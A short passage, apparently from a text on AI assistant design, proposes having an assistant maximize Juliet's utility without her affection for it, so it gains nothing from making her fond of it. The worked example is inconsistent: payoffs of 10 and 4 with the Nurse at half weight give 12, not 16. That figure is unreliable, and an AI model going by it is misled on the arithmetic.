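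The designer can remove these loops by having the assistant maximize the utility Juliet would have if she still cared about other people but not about the assistant. If Juliet's payoff is 10 and the Nurse's is 4, this utility is 16, and the assistant counts the Nurse's payoff half as much as Juliet's. Below the limit, the assistant ranks outcomes exactly as it would under the full equations, because other people's feelings about an agent never change its effective weights. It also gains nothing directly by making Juliet fond of it. However, the designer has to know how satisfied Juliet would be without her affection for the assistant, and it may not be possible to separate that affection from the rest of her satisfaction in her ratings.
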